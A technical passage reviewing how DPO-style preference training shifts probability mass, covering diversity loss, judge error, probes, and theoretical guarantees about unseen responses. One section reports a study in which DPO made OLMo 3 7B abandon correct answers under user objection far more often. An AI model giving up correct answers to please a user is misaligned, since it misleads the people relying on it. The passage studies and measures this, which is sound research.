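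We can sort responses into groups by what they mean or do, then compare each group's share of samples from the two models. Gains and losses within a group cancel, so the mass that moves between groups cannot exceed the mass that moves between strings. The refusal experiment used this method with two groups.

Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions during training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured both in 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. For story prompts, variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason before answering, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across 15 tasks, the version trained to answer directly lost 38% of the base model's variety of meaning during SFT and another 23% during DPO.

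Fortier, Chen and West (2026) also found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that most of the narrowing happens before DPO. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models. Answers to the same request were already very similar after SFT, and DPO made them only modestly more similar.

Similarity scores like these show that mass has concentrated, but not where. If every answer switched from refusing to complying, the answers could stay just as similar to one another. Named categories are better for showing where the mass went. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice, measured how often *OLMo-2* 7B failed to serve the user's goal in one particular way. The rate was 52.3% in both the base model and the SFT model, then dropped to 13.8% after DPO. That is an improvement on this measure, but two models with the same failure rate could still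 differ in length, style or anything else the categories don't cover.

### Judges' mistakes and rare outcomes

A human or automated judge has to sort the samples into groups, and its mistakes distort the result. If a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, a true rise in bad answers from 10% to 30% is measured as a rise from 13.5% to 30.5%. The measured shift has the right direction but is 17 percentage points instead of 20.

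The problem is worse if the judge makes different mistakes on the two models. Suppose DPO changes only the style of the answers, and the judge now flags 8% of good answers as bad instead of 5%. If 10% of answers are bad both before and after DPO, the measured rate of bad answers rises by 2.7 percentage points even though no mass moved from good answers to bad ones. One can guard against this by checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each model.

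Rare outcomes are also hard to measure. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, the same judge flags about 51 in 1,000, of which 50 are fine. Even a perfect judge may find no bad answers, because the sample may contain none. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of this in 500 independent samples is $(1-r)^{500}$. That chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.6%, so finding none puts the rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 6,000 bad answers in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples with no bad answers.

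The limit applies only to prompts like those sampled. Five hundred answers to one prompt give a limit for that prompt alone. To get a limit on the average rate across a set of prompts, one can draw 500 of them at random and sample one answer to each. Detecting a small shift takes a large sample even when the outcome is common. With 500 answers from each model, the difference between two shares near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

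### Reading token distributions and following probes

We can avoid sampling error by reading the model's probabilities directly, as Razin and colleagues did for one-token answers. This also gives us the probabilities of tokens too rare to turn up in a sample.

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long answers. It fed rejected responses to the model before and after training and measured, at every position, how much probability some tokens had lost and which tokens had gained it. For Llama-2-7B trained with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, 77% of the released mass went to the base model's ten most likely tokens. The single largest gainer received only 4%. Training three times as long barely changed either figure. A reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the base model's on about two thirds of prompts.

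SimPO, a related loss that averages log-probabilities over the length of a response and has no reference model, gave a very different result. After the shorter training run, only 4% of the released mass had moved to the ten most likely tokens, and the model's samples had degenerated into strings of unrelated words. The reward model scored these samples above the base model's answers on only 7% of prompts. The token measurements showed the damage, but a badly chosen check for repetitive or nearly empty answers missed it, flagging just 0.7% of the samples.

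Measuring next-token probabilities at positions in a rejected response also has a weakness, because the trained model might never write that response. Likely tokens also don't guarantee a good answer. "Yes" and "No" can both be among the ten most likely tokens after a question, so mass moving from one to the other would count as staying on likely tokens even if the new answer were wrong.

Fixed probes are a list of responses whose log-probabilities researchers follow during training. Ren and Sutherland's response families are the most extensive example, while *Stable Preference Optimization* followed one outside response. Probes can reveal changes in responses far too improbable to sample, and using the same list throughout makes checkpoints easy to compare. But the list has to include the responses that gain probability, and people are poor at guessing which ones will. In *Mass Producing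 Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), machine-learning researchers predicted the side effects of training datasets with 63% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The researchers who built those datasets wanted surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

Well-chosen probes can still show which answers gained probability and which lost it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce. The probability of "pesto" rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while "ketchup" fell from 72% to 6% over the same training.

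Parikh also compared market-leading brands with the brands that many current models prefer to recommend, such as Brooks instead of Nike for running shoes. In three open models, DPO raised the probability of picking the model-preferred brand by 11 to 24 percentage points. OLMo 3 is unlikely to have learned this directly from its 260,000 preference pairs, since Parikh's search for brand recommendations found only three chosen answers that named the brand that gained. That brand was not usually the base model's second choice, contrary to what the simplest version of the squeezing account would suggest.

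The probability a probe assigns to an answer can differ from how often the model gives that answer. To measure brand picks, Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and read the probability of each brand. On lists written by the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B, the recommended brand's share rose from 37% to 51% after DPO, but in sampled replies it rose only from 34% to 36%. The two methods agreed much more closely for the other two models. The gap may exist because OLMo 3 7B seldom starts a reply with "I'd pick".

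| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | How much mass left a training pair | Which responses gained, and all changes on new prompts |
| Fixed probes | Changes in very improbable responses, step by step | Gainers that are not on the list |
| Full token distribution | Every gainer and loser at one position, without sampling error | What whole answers mean |
| Sampling with a judge | Which kinds of answer gained or lost, on any prompt | Rare outcomes, and differences the categories ignore |

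### A traced case: giving in to a user who is wrong

Few studies classify a model's outputs just before and after DPO and also examine the preference pairs that caused the change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does both for OLMo 3 7B. Sycophantic agreement here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects.

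The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." An answer counted as sycophantic if the model switched to a wrong option. This rule sorts answers into two groups and leaves little room for a judge's opinion. Because all models start from correct answers, differences in knowledge do not distort the comparison.

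In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Blank and colleagues also trained the SFT model on these pairs alone, and again with the labels reversed.

| Training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on all pairs | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on the Qwen pairs | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the Qwen pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |

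The result with reversed labels is the most convincing evidence. The prompts and responses were the same, so the direction of the preference must account for the difference. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which also suggests that the contrast within pairs matters more than the chosen responses.

Someone reading the pairs would not have predicted the result. Only 4% contained multi-turn conversations, and just 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so these pairs favoured resisting the user. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged did not reduce the behaviour.

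The better predictor was who wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Their reasoning is that if one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is

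$$\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

with $p_C$ and $p_R$ the two writers' distributions. DPO then raises the probability of whatever the first writer is relatively more likely to say. Extending this to conversations unlike any in the data is a large step, but the 15 models support it. The effect also appeared in Tulu 3 8B, whose sycophancy fell slightly with its original preference data and more than doubled with pairs from the two Qwen models.

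Blank and colleagues recorded only the answer that each model produced at temperature zero, so the rise from 12% to 32% does not measure how much probability mass moved. If training lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.51 to 0.49 and a single wrong answer has the rest, only 0.02 of the mass moves, but the recorded answer changes. If training lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.55, 0.40 of the mass moves and the recorded answer stays the same. The answers are short enough to measure the mass directly, by adding up the probabilities of the correct options and of the incorrect options separately, before and after DPO.

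## What offline guarantees assume about unseen responses

DPO is meant to find the same policy as RLHF, and many papers call the two methods equivalent. They are equivalent under certain conditions. One of these concerns unseen responses, and offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, seldom meets it.

### When the two methods agree

In Proposition 1, Kim and colleagues restate the claim that the best policy for the true reward $r^*$ in RLHF also minimizes the DPO loss. To prove it, suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that a share $\sigma(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2))$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. With unlimited labels, the average loss on this pair is lowest when the model's implicit rewards predict the same share, so the implicit reward gap equals the true gap. If this holds for every pair of responses, the implicit reward differs from $r^*$ only by a constant for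 each prompt, and only one policy satisfies this because probabilities sum to one.

The argument holds only if the preference model holds, each pair has enough labels to reveal the true shares, and the comparisons link all possible responses, as in the comparison graph. Training must also reach the exact minimum within a class of models that includes the best policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every response. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

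Many policies minimize the loss if the comparisons leave some responses out, as the comparison graph showed. Kim and colleagues confirm in Lemma 1 that a minimizer can divide the remaining probability among those responses in any way.

### A disputed extra condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for one more condition, that the best RLHF policy must itself give the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. It doesn't always do so. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Then the best policy has

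$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r^*(y^+)-r^*(y^-)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, and 55% of people prefer the chosen one. The reward gap is then 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by $e^2$, or 7.4, but the rejected response is still 13.5 times as likely as the chosen one.

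According to the paper's Theorem 3.5, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair. The example contradicts the "only if", because with labels split 55 to 45, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the same ratio of 13.5 to 1. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the algebra works whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and says that the objectives differ because DPO's optimum has an infinite gap. But an infinite gap comes from unanimous labels, where the condition about having enough labels fails, and it separates the two methods even when $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair.

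The paper is more convincing about training that stops early, when the loss may have fallen even though the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs with $\beta=0.1$, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. That is almost the same as the share of pairs in which the reference model gave the chosen response a lower probability, because the reward term averaged only 0.20 while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69. The chosen response can be less probable simply because it is longer. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}=-47$, the weight on DPO's updates for the pair shrinks from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally probable, so training may never reach that point.

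Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires a wider gap before the updates fade. They tested it on reference models deliberately trained on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this training, CPO won 27.6% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO won 17.2%. With an ordinary reference model and a different judge, the figures were 26.6% and 25.1%. CPO's theorem guarantees that, with a large enough margin, the optimal policy ranks each chosen response above its rejected one. This guarantee constrains only the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that assigns 0.001 to the chosen response, 0 to the rejected one and 0.999 to unseen responses satisfies it.

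### How much reward the data leave unknown

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that we somehow know the exact reward of every response in the data. If the trained model puts total probability $m$ on unseen responses, its expected reward is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{seen}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r^*(x,y)\;+\sum_{y\ \text{unseen}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r^*(x,y)$$

The second sum can be anything from 0 to $mR$, and the data cannot narrow that range. For the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) from Xu's counterexample, with $R=1$ and a reward of 0.8 for the chosen response, the expected reward is between 0.08 and 0.98. If only 0.02 of the probability were on the unseen response, the range would be 0.02 wide.

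With long responses, $m$ is close to one even before DPO, because a model rarely writes a response that appears word for word in its training data. The range is then about $R$ wide, which makes it uninformative. Any useful guarantee has to assume that what a model learns about some responses carries over to others.

The theorems start from the learned reward's average error over the reference model's responses and bound how much larger that average can be over the trained model's responses. A response with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward error of 1 adds only 0.001 to the first average. If the trained model gives it a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.9 to the second. Its contribution grows by a factor of 900, the ratio of the two probabilities. The theorems use this ratio, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, to measure coverage.

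### Covering every policy, or only nearby ones

Song and colleagues assume that the reference model generates the responses and that the squared error of DPO's implicit reward, averaged over them, is at most $\varepsilon$. This is generous to DPO, since comparisons alone cannot fix the constant in the reward. Let $J$ be the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. If no policy can give any response more than $C$ times its reference probability, their Theorem 4.1 says that

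$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\!\left(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This guarantee bounds the quality of the model's outputs, with the penalty included, but doesn't cover the chosen responses. Its condition is also very demanding. If any policy is possible, $C$ is one divided by the smallest reference probability, so a single answer with probability $10^{-30}$ makes $C$ at least $10^{30}$.

By Proposition 4.1, without this global coverage, some policy meets the same accuracy requirement and yet has $J=-\infty$. The proof again uses three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the first two have a true reward of 0, $\beta=1$, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both. Each then has probability $0.5e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. The KL penalty is infinite because the reference model never gives that response.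 The expected reward is much less affected, since at most $0.095R$ depends on the third response. If the third response had a reference probability of one in a million instead of zero, the penalty would be about 1. Accuracy on the data therefore cannot guarantee a good $J$, but the infinite loss depends on the same exact zero as Xu's counterexample.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues need coverage only of policies near the reference model. If the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy for it has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference model. Theorem 4.2 gives the same kind of bound, with $C$ replaced by the largest ratio among policies within that distance. Developers can enforce the limit by clipping a reward model's scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. This weaker condition is still demanding, because with $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$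 the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on responses that the model generates during training, which need no labels. On TL;DR with Pythia 2.8B, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

Song and colleagues also describe a case in which both training responses should lose probability. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the reward and the policy's logits are linear in these features. The data compare only the first two responses. The reward weights printed in the paper make the first response the best, but swapping the weights gives the example described in the text. With rewards rescaled to 0.1, 0.55 and 1, $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, the best policy is (0.20, 0.31, 0.49). DPO can find this policy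 because the reward gap between the first two responses determines the gap between the second and third. Both compared responses lose probability to the unseen one, and the model improves. This good outcome depends on the assumption of linearity, because the same data would produce the same policy even if the third response were worthless.

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, DPO raised the probability of the best unseen response. In another with 500 unrelated responses, the unseen half also gained probability on average, although the data contained no information about the quality of those responses.

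### Choosing cautiously among the minimizers

If many policies fit the data, a training method can favor one that would do the least harm if the method's assumptions about unseen responses were wrong, an approach called pessimism. Fisch and colleagues add the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which grows when the model assigns little probability to responses that the reference model would give. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for a reward function $r$, then $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$ equals the improvement of $\pi_r$ over the reference model in the RLHF objective for $r$. Among reward functions that fit the data equally well, the penalty therefore selects the one whose best policy improves least on the reference model by this measure.

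If a model can adjust each response separately, the DPO loss determines only the ratios within each connected part of the comparison graph, and the penalty is lowest when each part keeps its total reference probability. With reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and one comparison between the first two responses, the third, unseen response stays at 0.2. At $\beta=1$ and a penalty weight of 0.25, the trained probabilities are (0.73, 0.07, 0.20), and they approach (0.8, 0, 0.2) as the weight goes to zero. Among the policies that Corollary 1 of Fisch and colleagues allows, the penalty selects the one that moves no mass outside the pair.

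Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that such a penalty can fail if the model class is restricted. They class Fisch and colleagues' method as "DPO+SFT" because its penalty amounts to SFT on the reference model's own responses. Their example has four responses to one prompt and only two candidate reward functions. Both functions give $a_0$ a reward of 0.5 and $a_3$ a reward of 0. One gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0, and the other swaps them. With 10 training pairs, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have a reference probability of 0.05, and there is a fair chance that neither appears in the data. If neither does, both functions fit the data equally well, and DPO may pick the wrong one.

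The table gives the policies for $\beta=0.1$ when $a_1$ is the good response but training has selected the reward function that favours $a_2$. The last row is an exception, explained below.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ (good) | $a_2$ (bad) | $a_3$ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, with or without the penalty | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
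| Chi-squared method | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| DPO with the penalty, averages allowed | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Under DPO, both responses in the data, $a_0$ and $a_3$, lose nearly all their probability to a bad unseen one. The penalty doesn't help because it has the same value for both candidate reward functions. If the class also included averages of the two, the penalty would select the equally weighted average, which gives the last row. Existing guarantees for DPO+SFT assume that the class includes such averages, which Huang and colleagues consider unrealistic for neural networks.

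Their own method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. With $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it replaces $\log\rho$ by

$$\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

and clips the resulting reward gap. The extra $\rho$ comes from adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared deviation of $\rho$ from 1. As $\rho$ goes from 10 to 11, DPO's implicit reward rises by only $0.095\beta$, while that of χPO rises by $1.095\beta$. A response therefore needs a much smaller gain in probability to express the same reward. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the mixed penalty multiplies a response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are 11 and 22,026.

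Theorem 3.1 assumes that the reference model generates both responses in each of $n$ pairs and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The class $\Pi$ of possible policies must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty, and no policy in it may have an implicit reward gap larger than $V$. Let $J$ now be the expected true reward alone, and let $C^{\pi}$ be the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses of policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for every comparison policy $\pi$ and up to a constant factor,

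$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\; Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\beta\,C^{\pi}\;+\;\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}$$

The first term is the error in judging the comparison policy from limited data. The second is the loss from staying close to the reference, which a larger $\beta$ enforces more strongly. The third bounds the damage from overrated responses and grows as $\beta$ shrinks. Choosing the best $\beta$ for a given comparison policy leaves only a term like the first, and halving that term takes four times as many pairs.

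The χPO bound depends on $C^{\pi}$ for the comparison policy, while bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. A policy that gives only the best tenth of the reference model's answers has $C^{\pi}=10$, however long the answers are, so the bound can guarantee that χPO comes close to it. A policy that always gives one particular answer with probability $10^{-30}$ under the reference model has $C^{\pi}=10^{30}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee of matching it. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

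In their experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual $\beta=0.05$ and one training pass, the methods performed about equally. χPO helped most when training was long or the penalty was weak, although its performance also declined over four passes at $\beta=0.05$.

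### Promises about the chosen response's probability

None of the quality bounds requires chosen responses to become more probable. Kim and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that one gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict. A response that wins 70% of the time loses probability if the model predicts 80%. The theorem does not account for updates for other responses, which can reverse the result.

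*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* looks for penalties that do not favour displacement among those of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(\rho)$, where $f(\rho)=\rho\log\rho$ gives the KL divergence. Lemma 1 shows that the loss derived from such a penalty also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The loss therefore does not determine whether the model should stay close to the reference model on responses outside the dataset.

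Lemma 2 describes the best policies for the weaker objective. Suppose some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of every response in the data, and $f$ reaches its minimum at a value $c$ no greater than 1. Then the best policies give every response in the data, chosen or rejected, at most $c$ times its reference probability. Lowering a seen response's probability to that level reduces the penalty, and the freed mass can go to the unseen response without making the objective worse. For DPO, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, and for χPO it is about 0.57.

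In the paper, $f$ is displacement-resistant if its minimum occurs at 1 or above. SquaredPO uses $f(\rho)=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. Under the lemma, seen responses still end at or below their reference probability, so the condition means their probability is not forced to fall, but it doesn't ensure that it rises. By the paper's own account, it has proved the condition necessary but not sufficient.

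SquaredPO's loss can still reward displacement. In the first section's example, the chosen and rejected probabilities start at 0.4 and 0.1, and DPO's loss is the same whether they move to 0.8 and 0.04 or to 0.2 and 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, SquaredPO's loss is 0.57 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, so it is lower when both responses lose probability. SquaredPO's practical advantage may be that a modest fall in the rejected response's probability is enough to bring the loss near its minimum, after which the updates shrink.

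SquaredPO also made lasting falls in the probability of chosen responses rarer in a second model. When Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, 35.57% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass of DPO also fell in each of the next three, compared with 1.64% under SquaredPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after one pass over TL;DR, SquaredPO and DPO had nearly equal length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, at 29.2% and 29.6%. Limiting displacement did not by itself produce better answers. After four passes, χPO's win rate on summaries against the original model was 48.3%, slightly below SquaredPO's and far above DPO's.

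### Data closer to the model's own answers

Without changing the loss, developers can narrow the gap between the training responses and those the model writes. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled for helpfulness and safety. When they ran DPO on a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, an unrelated instruction-following dataset, 55.4% of its answers were safe. When they ran SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO, and used the result as the starting point and reference model, 71.8% were safe. The average helpfulness score also rose, from −4.19 to −1.62.

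To bring the training data closer to the model's own outputs, they then generated new responses with the SFT model, labelled them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Repeating this with the latest model as the reference each time raised the safety rate further, close to PPO's.

Both results are consistent with the coverage theorems, but neither isolates the effect of coverage. SFT on safe answers also teaches safety directly, and labels on new responses add information the original dataset lacked. Kim and colleagues recommend the same repeated procedure on theoretical grounds, because each round moves the data towards responses the current model can produce. They also advise including more high-quality responses, since training only on a model's own weak answers provides no direct evidence about better ones.

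Training on the model's own responses does not guarantee that chosen responses gain probability, as the mathematics experiments of Yan and colleagues showed.
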